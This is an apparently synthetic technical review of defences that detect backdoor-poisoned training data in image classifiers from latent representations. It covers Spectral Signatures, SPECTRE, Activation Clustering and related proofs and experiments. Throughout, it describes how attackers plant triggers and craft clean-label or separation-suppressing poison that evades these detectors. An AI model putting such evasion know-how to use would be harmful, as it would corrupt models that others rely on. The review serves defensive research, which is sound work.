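# Detecting backdoored training data from the structure of latent representations

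## How backdoored training data appears in a model's internal representations

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants the rule by tampering with some of the model's training examples. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

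Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, altered training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one example, they turned one pixel near the bottom right corner of aeroplane photographs grey and labelled the results "bird". A human viewer could mistake the grey pixel for a bit of cloud. Attacks of this kind needed as few as 250 altered images. The resulting networks classified 92–93% of untouched test images correctly, about as well as a network trained on clean data, but they assigned close to 90% of test images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

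An altered photograph of this kind is a poisoned sample, and one the attacker has left alone is a benign sample. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs, here "bird". Accuracy on held-out pictures does not expose the attack, because those pictures lack the trigger. One family of defences therefore examines the training data. The defender passes every training example through a model, records what the model computes internally, and tests whether the examples that share a label form the kind of group that benign samples would.

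### What the attacker and the defender control

The attacker must be able to tamper with the training data, and there are several ways to do this when the dataset is large. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted files on the web for data-harvesting programs to collect, and others who send samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. A dishonest curator or crowdsourcing worker could also corrupt the data. The attacker chooses the trigger, the samples to alter and often their labels, and may know the network's architecture and training algorithm, but does not run the training. Once the model is in use, the attacker must also be able to give it inputs that contain the trigger.

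Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call this arrangement partial control in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. Under full control, the attacker trains the model and delivers it to the victim. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assumed full control in *BadNets*, one of the papers that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks. Their victim outsources the training or downloads a ready-made model. Such a victim has no training set to inspect, so the detectors discussed here do not help. They also do not help when someone edits a model's weights after training. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that this kind of attack may leave no signature in the training data.

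Under partial control, the defender has the entire training set, chooses the model and training procedure, and can inspect every number the model computes, but knows nothing about the attack. The detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) must work without being told whether the data contain poison, how much, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. It does require a clean reference set, a small collection of samples known to be benign, with 30 per class by default. At that size, the defender must vet 300 images for a ten-class problem and 3,000 for a hundred classes, which is considerable work. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) designed the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* to need no trusted data.

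### Kinds of attack

Four terms for attacks recur in the literature. A dirty-label attack gives poisoned samples a false label, as with the aeroplanes labelled "bird". A clean-label attack alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. A source-specific attack uses a trigger that works only on inputs from one or a few chosen classes, so the model might classify a marked aeroplane as a bird but still recognise a marked truck. In an all-to-all attack, the target class depends on the input's true class. In the version that Gu and colleagues built for handwritten digits, the trigger makes the model classify each digit as the next one up. The terms can overlap because the first two describe labels and the others describe which classes the trigger connects.

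Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels on poisoned images because a person inspecting the data could easily spot a false one, such as an aeroplane labelled as a bird. These attacks are harder to carry out. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that adding a trigger to correctly labelled images tends to fail because the model can classify them by their ordinary content without relying on the trigger. The remedy is to perturb the images slightly so that their content is harder for the model to recognise and the trigger becomes the easier cue.

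### Why a trigger may leave a trace

Each layer of a neural network takes a vector of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The outputs are the layer's activations. The activations that an input produces at a chosen internal layer are its latent representation, and the space of these vectors is the layer's feature space. In one network that Tamang (2026) trained for *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, the inspected layer turns each CIFAR-10 image into a vector of 8,192 numbers. Each training example is therefore a point in feature space, and a defender can check which points lie close together.

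A typical classifier ends with a linear step that computes a weighted sum of the final representation for each class, then picks the class with the largest sum. Very different representations can get the same label, so two groups of images can both be labelled "bird" while lying in separate regions of the feature space. Chen and colleagues expect poisoned data to produce this separation, because the activations reflect which features led to the label. The network labels a benign picture of a bird by detecting features of birds, but it gives a poisoned aeroplane the same label because it detects features of aeroplanes together with the trigger.

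Tran and colleagues argue that training should enlarge the difference, because the grey pixel alone strongly indicates the label and amplifying it helps the network classify. Their detector could not find the signal in the raw images, where the trigger is tiny compared with the ordinary variation among photographs, but the signal stood out in the learned representations. Adding the poisoned aeroplanes to the bird class raised the top singular value, a measure of how widely the points spread along their most variable direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. Gu and colleagues had seen something similar in a traffic-sign detector, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was in the picture.

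*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two informal explanations for why poisoned and clean samples separate in latent space. The first is that the trigger's signal must be strong enough to override all the evidence in the image for its true class, which pushes the sample far from its neighbours. The second is that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its main task, so it need not represent poisoned and clean samples similarly. Both explanations fit dirty-label attacks best. In a clean-label attack, the image belongs to the class it is labelled with, so the trigger has less evidence to override and the poisoned sample shares more with the benign ones around it.

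### The premise and its variants

Qi and colleagues gave the premise its usual name, the latent separability assumption. In their formulation, poisoned and benign samples from the target class form separate clusters in the feature space of a model trained on the poisoned data, while every other class forms a single cluster. More loosely, latent separability means that poisoned and benign samples occupy distinguishable regions. Qi and colleagues confirmed this separation across a range of existing attacks, then designed attacks that suppress it.

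A backdoor requires triggered inputs to cross a decision boundary, but they don't have to separate from clean inputs in latent space. That they will separate is an assumption about what training produces. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an early case in which poisoned images barely separated from the target class. The detector of Tran and colleagues performed poorly on these images even when the poisoned class was known. It flagged 135 images in a class of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned.

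How clearly poisoned samples separate from clean ones also depends on the layer. *FLARE* (2024) found that, for an all-to-all attack with a visible patch, the poisoned samples stood apart in a network's shallow and middle layers but much less in its deep ones. For an all-to-all attack that warps images slightly, they did not stand apart at most layers. These comparisons used t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to a two-dimensional plot, and visible separation in such a plot is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate.

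Detectors that rely on poisoned and benign samples being separable also differ in how they characterize the poisoned group. Many treat poisoned samples as departures from a regular benign group. Tran and colleagues look for samples that lie far out along one direction, and Chen and colleagues test whether a class splits into two clusters. Yang and colleagues look for a drift that many samples share, after subtracting whatever a mixture of clean reference samples can explain. Other methods treat the poisoned group as the more regular one, because benign images of birds vary in many ways, whereas poisoned images share a trigger and may therefore form an unusually tight cluster. Both approaches are compatible with separability, but they lead to opposite decisions about which group to discard.

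### How much of the target class is poisoned

Attack papers usually report the fraction of the whole dataset that is poisoned. For a detector that examines one class at a time, the contaminated fraction is more informative. This is the fraction of samples with the target label that are poisoned, which Guo and colleagues call the class poisoning ratio.

The two are easy to relate. Let q be the share of the dataset that belongs to the target class before the attack, and let the attacker take samples amounting to a share p of the dataset from other classes and relabel them. The target label now covers a share q + p of the dataset, of which p is poisoned. The contaminated fraction is therefore

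p / (q + p).

With ten classes of equal size, q is 10%, and poisoning 1% of the dataset contaminates 1/11 of the target class, or about 9%. With a hundred equal classes, q is 1%, and the same 1% of poison makes up half of the class. The gap persists across other rates:

| Poisoned share of dataset (p) | Contaminated fraction, 10 equal classes | Contaminated fraction, 100 equal classes |
|---|---|---|
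| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |

Tamang checked the formula against real datasets. In a collection of 4,708 chest X-rays, the target class had 1,214 images before the attack and gained 471 poisoned ones, so 28% of its images were poisoned. In CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the target class grew to 10,000 images, half of them poisoned.

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples already belong to the target class, so the class does not grow. The contaminated fraction of the class is p / q, where p is the poisoned fraction of the whole training set and q is the target class's share of that set. Yang and colleagues, who report both the poisoning rate and the contaminated fraction for clean-label attacks, list 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10 as 10% of the target class. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, one of the same attacks reaches 10%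 of the target class with 0.1% poisoning.

In the lower right of the table, poisoned samples make up more than half of the class, so a rule that treats the smaller or more outlying group as suspicious will flag the benign images. Testing a detection method at 5% poisoning on a hundred classes is therefore quite different from testing it at the same rate on ten.

### Measuring a detector

For a detector that flags suspect samples, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples it flags. Some detectors instead score each sample without setting a cut-off. For these, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores above a random benign one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

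The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the target class, usually excluding inputs that already belong to that class. It shows whether the model has a working backdoor to detect, so Yang and colleagues kept only attacks with an ASR above 80% in their main comparison. Defenders can measure ASR again after removing the flagged samples and retraining, to check whether the attack still works.

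A low FPR is important because benign samples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. In a training set of 50,000 samples, 500 of them poisoned, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 2% would flag 495 poisoned samples and 990 benign ones, so two in three flags would be false. At the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1% for only one in ten flags to be false.

Published detectors vary widely in how many benign samples they flag. Against a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, Yang and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 98.2% and a false positive rate of 1.02% for their own method, so about half of the samples it flagged were benign. PSBD, which measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are randomly switched off, detected all 500 poisoned images, but its false positive rate of 11.31% means it also flagged roughly 5,600 benign ones.

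A high AUROC can hide the same problem. In one of Tamang's runs, 235 of the 4,708 X-rays were poisoned, and a spectral detector reached an AUROC of 0.941, which the software rated "excellent". Yet only 31% of the 235 highest-scoring images were poisoned.

The harm from false flags depends on what the defender does next. Discarding 990 images out of 50,000 may do little harm if they are spread evenly across classes, but if they all come from one class of 5,000, the model loses about a fifth of its genuine examples of that class. If a person has to inspect every flagged image, false flags take up time however they are distributed. The detector in the worked example also misses five poisoned samples, or 0.01% of the dataset. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on a face-recognition model that succeeded more than 90% of the time with about that share of poison. The trigger and the data were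 different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a TPR of 99% does not by itself mean that the backdoor is gone.

A defender who does not know whether an attack has occurred must also account for false alarms on clean data. Tamang trained five networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and applied a two-cluster test to each. The test flagged no images in three of the runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two, and he could not explain why.

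## What can be proved about separating poisoned from benign representations

A proof covers every attack that meets its conditions, while error rates measured in experiments apply to particular attacks on particular networks. To rely on a proof, the defender needs some reason to think its conditions hold. The best-known proof about latent representations accompanies Spectral Signatures, the detector of Tran and colleagues.

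### How Spectral Signatures works

The defender trains a network on the whole suspect dataset and chooses an internal layer, then treats one class at a time. For a class of n samples, let hᵢ be the latent representation of sample i, and let m be the average of all n. Subtracting m from each hᵢ centres the class at the origin. The defender then finds v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred points have the greatest variance. In linear algebra, v is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred representations, or equivalently the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. Each sample gets an outlier score equal to its squared projection onto v:

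τᵢ = ((hᵢ − m) · v)²

A sample scores highly if it lies far from the class average along v, in either direction. The defender discards the highest-scoring samples and trains a network from scratch on the rest. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models of program code, and Tamang later combined these scores with a clustering test.

The algorithm cannot determine how many samples to discard, so the defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples. The algorithm then removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. If the poison is confined to one class, at least 7,000 of those images are benign, a false positive rate of about 14%.

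### A sufficient condition

Let D be the distribution of benign representations in a class and W the distribution of poisoned ones. The contaminated fraction is ε, so the class as a whole follows the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, with mean μ. Let v be the top eigenvector of the covariance of F. Tran and colleagues define D and W as ε-spectrally separable if there is a cut-off t > 0 such that

P(|(X − μ) · v| > t) < ε for benign X, and

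P(|(X − μ) · v| < t) < ε for poisoned X.

A detector that uses this cut-off has a false positive rate below ε and a true positive rate above 1 − ε. This guarantees only that more than half of the samples it flags are poisoned, whatever the value of ε. For example, if 500 of the 10,000 samples in a class are poisoned, ε is 5%, so the detector flags more than 475 poisoned samples (95% of 500) and fewer than 475 benign ones (5% of 9,500).

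The paper's main lemma gives a condition under which separability holds. Suppose that D and W each have variance at most σ² in every direction, and let d be the distance between their means. Then they are ε-spectrally separable if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Rarer poison must therefore lie farther from the benign data. With σ = 1, the condition requires a distance of about 11 at 5% contamination and 24.5 at 1%. These figures apply to whole distributions. For a finite training set, the paper replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires ε to be below 1/4 and the number of samples to grow with the dimension of the feature space. The conclusion then holds with a probability of at least 90%.

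The proof first shows that a large enough gap between the means makes v nearly parallel to the line joining them, because the gap adds variance along that line. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean, to bound the overlap between the two groups along v.

Tran and colleagues state the lemma for every ε below one half, but the constant 6 is too small for the upper part of that range. As ε approaches one half, the class average moves towards the midpoint between the two groups, and a score based on distance from the average can no longer distinguish them. In a one-dimensional example with ε = 0.4 and σ = 1, the lemma requires d = 3.87. The benign mean is to the right of the poisoned mean, and each sample falls 1.22 to the right of its group's mean with probability 0.4 or 0.82 to the left with probability 0.6. Then 40% of benign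 samples lie 2.77 from the class average, while 40% of poisoned samples lie only 1.10 from it, so no cut-off satisfies both inequalities. At 5% contamination the constant is large enough. The problem matters for datasets with many classes, since poisoning 1% of a dataset with a hundred equal classes brings the contaminated fraction of the target class to one half.

### How benign variation hides poison

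The variance that poison adds is easy to calculate. Place the benign mean at 0 and the poisoned mean at d on the line that joins them. The class average is then at εd, so the benign group is centred εd away from it and the poisoned group (1 − ε)d away. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each group gives

(1 − ε)(εd)² + ε((1 − ε)d)² = ε(1 − ε)d².

Each group also varies around its own mean. If that variance is σ² along the line for both groups, the total variance along the line is

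σ² + ε(1 − ε)d².

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the total is 1 + 0.0475 × 144 = 7.84 when the means are 12 apart and 1.43 when they are 3 apart.

The benign samples might also have variance 2 in a direction perpendicular to the line between the means, perhaps because some birds appear against the sky and others against leaves. If the means are 12 apart, the variance is still greatest along the line between them, so v points along that line, but if they are only 3 apart, v points in the direction in which the background varies. Poisoned samples then score no higher than benign ones, and the detector discards birds with unusual backgrounds.

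Spectral Signatures fails in the second case only because it projects the representations onto the wrong direction. The poisoned mean is still three standard deviations from the benign mean. If both groups are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the means would catch 93% of the poisoned samples and flag about 7% of the benign ones.

The same example shows how conservative the lemma is. Because σ² must bound the variance in every direction, the background raises σ² to 2 and the required distance to 15.5. But the line between the means becomes the direction of greatest variance once d exceeds about 4.6.

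Measurements by Tran and colleagues support the same conclusion. Adding poisoned aeroplanes to the bird class moved the average representation by 6.19. If there were 500 aeroplanes among 5,500 images, as in the example they plotted, the poisoned and benign means were about 68 apart, and d² was roughly 4,600. The top singular value of the benign birds, 1,194, corresponds to a variance of about 285, for which the lemma would require a d² of about 18,800. The estimated d² was about a quarter of that, but in the runs they published for their main network with 500 poisoned images labelled "bird", the detector missed at most seven. The lemma explains why the method can work, but the method also worked in cases much like this one, where the lemma's condition did not hold.

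### The original Spectral Signatures experiments

Tran and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 using eight pairs of source and target classes, four chosen by hand and four at random. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, with varied positions and colours, and each attack added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The network was a ResNet, a common type of image classifier.

In the main table, one round of removal left no poisoned images in 9 of 16 runs. Partial removal was enough to disable the backdoors in the other 7. In the worst result, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A network trained on clean data gave the target label to 1.2% of the same triggered images.

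They also tested whether poisoned images are harder to detect in a more varied class, as the variance calculation suggests. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The detector removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. For these attacks, the difference between cars and pets outweighed the difference between cats and dogs.

The experiments favour the method in two ways. The reported results come from the layer where the detector removed the most poisoned images on average, and a defender could not choose that layer without knowing which images were poisoned. The experiments also did not test whether unusual but benign images could mislead the detector. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the paper was published, maintained this objection after reading the authors' reply.

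### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) aims to detect poison that lies in low-variance directions. It estimates how the benign samples vary, then rescales the feature space so that benign variance is the same in every direction, which is called whitening. In the worked example, whitening reduces the background's variance from 2 to 1 and leaves the variance along the line between the means at 1.43, which is now the largest.

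The defender does not know which samples are benign, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class would set the variance to 1 in every direction, including the one that separates the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses robust covariance estimation, which aims to recover the covariance of the benign majority despite the poison. The estimator searches for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies much more across the data than it would under a normal distribution with the same covariance. It discards the samples with the most extreme values of that function and repeats the search until it finds no such function.

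This takes a lot of data, so SPECTRE first projects the representations onto their k directions of greatest variance. If k is too small, the projection may drop the direction that separates poisoned samples from benign ones. If k is too large, the projection keeps directions in which benign samples have many extreme values, which distort the estimate.

After whitening, SPECTRE calculates a quantum entropy (QUE) score for each sample. Write zᵢ for the whitened representation and S for the covariance of all the whitened samples, poison included. The score is

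τᵢ = zᵢᵀQzᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)).

Here I is the identity matrix, Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, and ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of S. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary too much, and α sets how much more. At α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared length of zᵢ divided by k. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts, as in Spectral Signatures.

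Hayase and colleagues use the intermediate value α = 4 because scoring by either extreme, the top direction alone or the squared length, can fail. With 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, filtering by the top direction left 118 poisoned images in the data, filtering by squared length left 3, and filtering by the intermediate score left none. With 62 poisoned images divided among three triggers, filtering by squared length left 22, while the other two scores each left 5.

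To choose k, SPECTRE tries a range of values. For each one, it removes the suspected samples, whitens the whole class using the covariance of those that remain, and records the average QUE score. It picks the k with the highest average, because poison should stand out most when the covariance comes from data without it. This rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, whereas fixing k at 20 or 100 missed almost all the poison in some attacks. SPECTRE then selects the class with the highest best average score as the target. It found the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded on more than a third of test images. However, one class always has the highest score, so the procedure selects a target even when the data are clean. The defender must also estimate the amount of poison, as with Spectral Signatures.

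#### What the theory covers

The theorem behind SPECTRE bounds the error in estimating the covariance of the benign samples. If these samples follow a normal distribution in k dimensions and a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, the error is of order ε log(1/ε) with probability at least 90%. The estimator needs on the order of k²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem does not guarantee how many poisoned samples SPECTRE will find.

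The experiments use far less data than the theorem requires. The CIFAR-10 representations have 4,096 dimensions, so at 5% poisoning k²/ε² is about 6.7 billion without the projection. Projecting to k = 20 dimensions reduces this to 160,000, but a class has only about 5,000 images. The theorem motivates the design, but the evidence that SPECTRE detects poison is experimental.

*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* comes closer to a guarantee about the final model. In federated learning, many participants contribute data or updates to a shared model. The defence trains a second model from scratch on data from the participants that a filter classifies as benign, and stops training early. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting with SPECTRE as the filter, this prevents the model from learning the backdoor.

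#### The original experiments

Hayase and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with poisoned trucks labelled "deer". They compared SPECTRE with the scoring rule from Spectral Signatures, and each method removed 1.5 times as many samples from the target class as the attacker had added. The three-pixel attack divides the poisoned images into three groups, each marked with a different pixel, and uses all three pixels at test time. A periodic trigger is a faint wave pattern across the image.

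| Trigger and number of poisoned images | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR, no defence | ASR after Spectral Signatures | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 471 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel, 250 | 103 | 249 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 | 0 | 122 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, 500 | 147 | 486 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
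| One periodic pattern, 500 | 19 | 493 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Two periodic patterns, 125 | 0 | 124 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

The first three rows fit the variance calculation. Halving the number of poisoned images roughly halves the variance they add, and when there are few enough, the direction of greatest variance reflects differences among the benign deer images instead. With 125 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures removed about 187 benign deer images and no poisoned ones, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than before. Dividing the poisoned images among several triggers also weakens the signal, because each group adds variance in its own direction and contains only some of the poisoned images.

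SPECTRE did equally well against clean-label attacks. When the attacker altered 125 images of deer with small perturbations and a corner pattern, Spectral Signatures found one of them and SPECTRE found all 125. Robust estimation accounted for much of SPECTRE's advantage in the dirty-label tests. Against 125 images with a one-pixel trigger, whitening with the ordinary covariance found 51, and the robust version found 124.

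These results depend partly on the choice of trucks and deer. In their appendix, Hayase and colleagues repeat the pixel attacks with other pairs of classes, and some of these attacks succeed against every defence they tested. With 125 dogs labelled "cat" and three trigger pixels, SPECTRE removed only one poisoned image, and the attack still succeeded 66.8% of the time. With 500 aeroplanes labelled "truck", it removed 374, but the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time with the remaining 126. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the poisoned and benign images at an earlier layer than the one they inspected, so whitening the representations at the inspected layer cannot separate them.

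*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), a later study of attacks on small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones, also reports mixed results. SPECTRE separated the poison well on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection, even though the testers specified which class to examine.

### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

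The proofs so far assume that benign data has bounded variance or follows a normal distribution. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defence needs some assumption of this sort, because a trigger can be the same kind of thing as a naturally occurring feature.

Their main example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures without changing the labels. A network trained on the result tends to classify other animals and objects as cats when someone adds a hat. The hats work as a trigger, but a dataset could contain many cats in hats without any attacker. In a second example, a network trained on unmodified ImageNet can classify a picture as a tennis ball when someone adds a tennis ball to it. Earlier researchers had found that antlers do the same for deer in CIFAR-10.

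A dataset might contain pictures of cats in hats because an attacker added the hats or because the photographers happened to photograph cats wearing them. If the dataset is identical either way, a detector that sees only the data must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A better feature space or statistical test can't fix this.

A defender may still be able to detect a grey pixel in the corner of a photograph by reasonably assuming that such a pixel is not a natural feature of birds. But detection depends on assumptions of this kind, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Latent separability is one example, and Khaddaj and colleagues point to the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress it. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that learning from poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on benign ones.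 A hat used as a trigger violates the first of these assumptions, and clean-label attacks can violate the second.

#### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly k other examples with the feature are in the training set. The output here is a measure of how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature at k is the gain from one more example:

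s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The assumption is that the trigger, which appears in p training samples, is stronger by some margin δ than every other feature that appears in p samples. A feature's strength is measured when the training set includes a given fraction of the samples that contain it.

This assumption is appealing because it is tied to the attacker's aim. The model should not respond to the trigger without poisoned samples and should respond strongly with all p of them, so the trigger's strength must be high at some number of poisoned samples in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger instead.

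Measuring the strength of an unknown feature requires knowing how each training sample affects the model's output on every other sample. The method estimates these effects with datamodels, which approximate the output on an example as a weighted sum over the training samples. Khaddaj and colleagues fitted the weights by training 100,000 networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They prove that if the approximation is accurate enough relative to δ, the poisoned samples are the unique solution to the problem of finding the group of p samples that most increase the model's output on one another.

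The proof applies to the exact solution, which is impractical to compute and requires knowing p. The working algorithm tries several group sizes, runs a thousand approximate searches for each, and scores samples by how often they appear in the results. Across eight attacks, its AUROC ranged from 0.744 to 0.955.

The strongest-feature assumption failed in one of the eight cases, a dirty-label attack in which 5% of the data was poisoned. Random halves of the training set contained enough poisoned samples for the model to learn the trigger fully, so adding more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A test of the assumption gave an AUROC of only 0.609, which rose to 0.993 when the networks trained on 30% of the data instead of half. The assumption can therefore fail because the attack is too successful, and a defender who does not know how much of the data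 is poisoned would not know what fraction to train on.

Khaddaj and colleagues also compared defences by the model's accuracy in assigning triggered images to their true classes. In a dirty-label attack with 1.5% poisoning, accuracy was 19.9% without a defence, 31.0% after Spectral Signatures, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 85.1% after their own method. Against a clean-label attack with 5% poisoning, Spectral Signatures reached 85.6%. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence that does not use latent representations, matched or exceeded their method in six of the eight attacks. SPECTRE performed far worse in this comparison than in its original evaluation, which used a different network and different attacks.

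### A guarantee about false positives

A guarantee can hold without any assumption about the attack if it concerns only benign inputs. Xian, Wang and colleagues proved one in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), but for a different setting, in which the defender has a trained model and must decide whether each new input contains a trigger. This defender cannot see the training data but has a clean reference set, of 1,000 samples by default.

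The method works with any numerical score that is higher for more suspicious inputs. The defender scores the n reference samples, chooses a maximum false positive rate α, and chooses a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The cut-off is the value below which the following share of reference scores fall:

1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

The detector flags any input that scores above the cut-off. The last term allows for the limited size of the reference set. It comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far the distribution of scores in a sample can differ from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false positive rate on new benign inputs is then at most α.

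The theorem requires the reference samples and the new benign inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. Their scores must also be independent, identically distributed and continuous, and α must be larger than the safety margin. With 1,000 reference samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3%, so the method can guarantee a rate of 5% but not 1%. Guaranteeing 1% would take about 18,400 reference samples, and 0.1% about 1.8 million. The theorem is of little practical help when poison is so rare that most flags are correct only at a rate near 0.1%.

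Xian and colleagues score an input by how far its latent representation lies from the average of the reference set, after adjusting for the set's covariance. If the defender uses the same samples to calculate this average and to set the cut-off, those samples will tend to score lower than new inputs, which breaks the condition on the scores. Xian and colleagues reduce the problem by stabilising the covariance estimate and using a statistical test to check that held-out scores have a similar distribution, though passing such a test does not prove that the distributions are the same. The defender could satisfy the condition directly by using one part of the reference set to build the score and another to set the cut-off, but this would require a larger safety margin.

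The guarantee may not hold when a defender filters training data, because the network has fitted those samples and may represent them differently from reference samples it has never seen. The two sets of scores would then have different distributions. The guarantee also covers only the average false positive rate over all benign inputs. In a dataset with ten equal classes, an overall rate of 5% could mean that half of one class is flagged and none of the others.

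The theorem does not guarantee how much poison the detector will catch. A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would have a false positive rate of 5% and would miss 95% of the triggered inputs. Xian and colleagues note that the true positive rate cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the distribution of triggered inputs. They derive the best possible score for a simple case, with normally distributed data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed vector of known length to every input. For real networks, they rely on experiments. Their score reached an AUROC of at least 0.92 against all ten attacks they tested on CIFAR-10. On a collection of German traffic signs, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 and was lowest for TaCT, an attack designed to hide triggered inputs in latent space.

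## Experiments that ask whether a class forms one cluster or two

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE score each sample individually, and the defender has to decide how many of the highest-scoring samples to discard. Activation Clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in the same year as Spectral Signatures, splits each class into two groups and then tests whether one of the groups is poisoned. If so, the defender discards or relabels that whole group.

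### Activation Clustering

The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, passes every training sample through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues found that using this layer alone worked better than combining it with earlier layers. The defender then takes one class at a time and reduces each sample's activations to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative in very high dimensions. This step uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as ten.

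The defender then runs k-means clustering with k = 2. The algorithm places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, and moves the centres to reduce the squared distances between samples and their centres. It always returns two clusters, even when the class contains no poisoned samples, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide this.

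The method that needs the least computation is to compare the sizes of the two clusters. In one set of experiments, clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. The defender decides what share of a class an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and flags any cluster that makes up less than that share.

A second test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette is

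(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Averaged over a class, the score was at most 0.11 for every clean class and at least 0.13 for eight of the ten poisoned classes. The other two scored 0.10 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, but one class of road signs scored 0.09 with or without poison.

The third test, exclusionary reclassification, removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed samples. Let l be the number that the new network assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. Poisoned aeroplanes labelled "bird" should mostly be classified as aeroplanes, so the defender treats the cluster as poison if l/p is below 1. This test separated the cases best, with poisoned clusters scoring at most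 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. It requires a full training run for each cluster, and it relies on the poisoned samples being mislabelled. In a clean-label attack, the removed images belong to their labelled class, so classifying them correctly would give a high l/p and the test would miss the poison.

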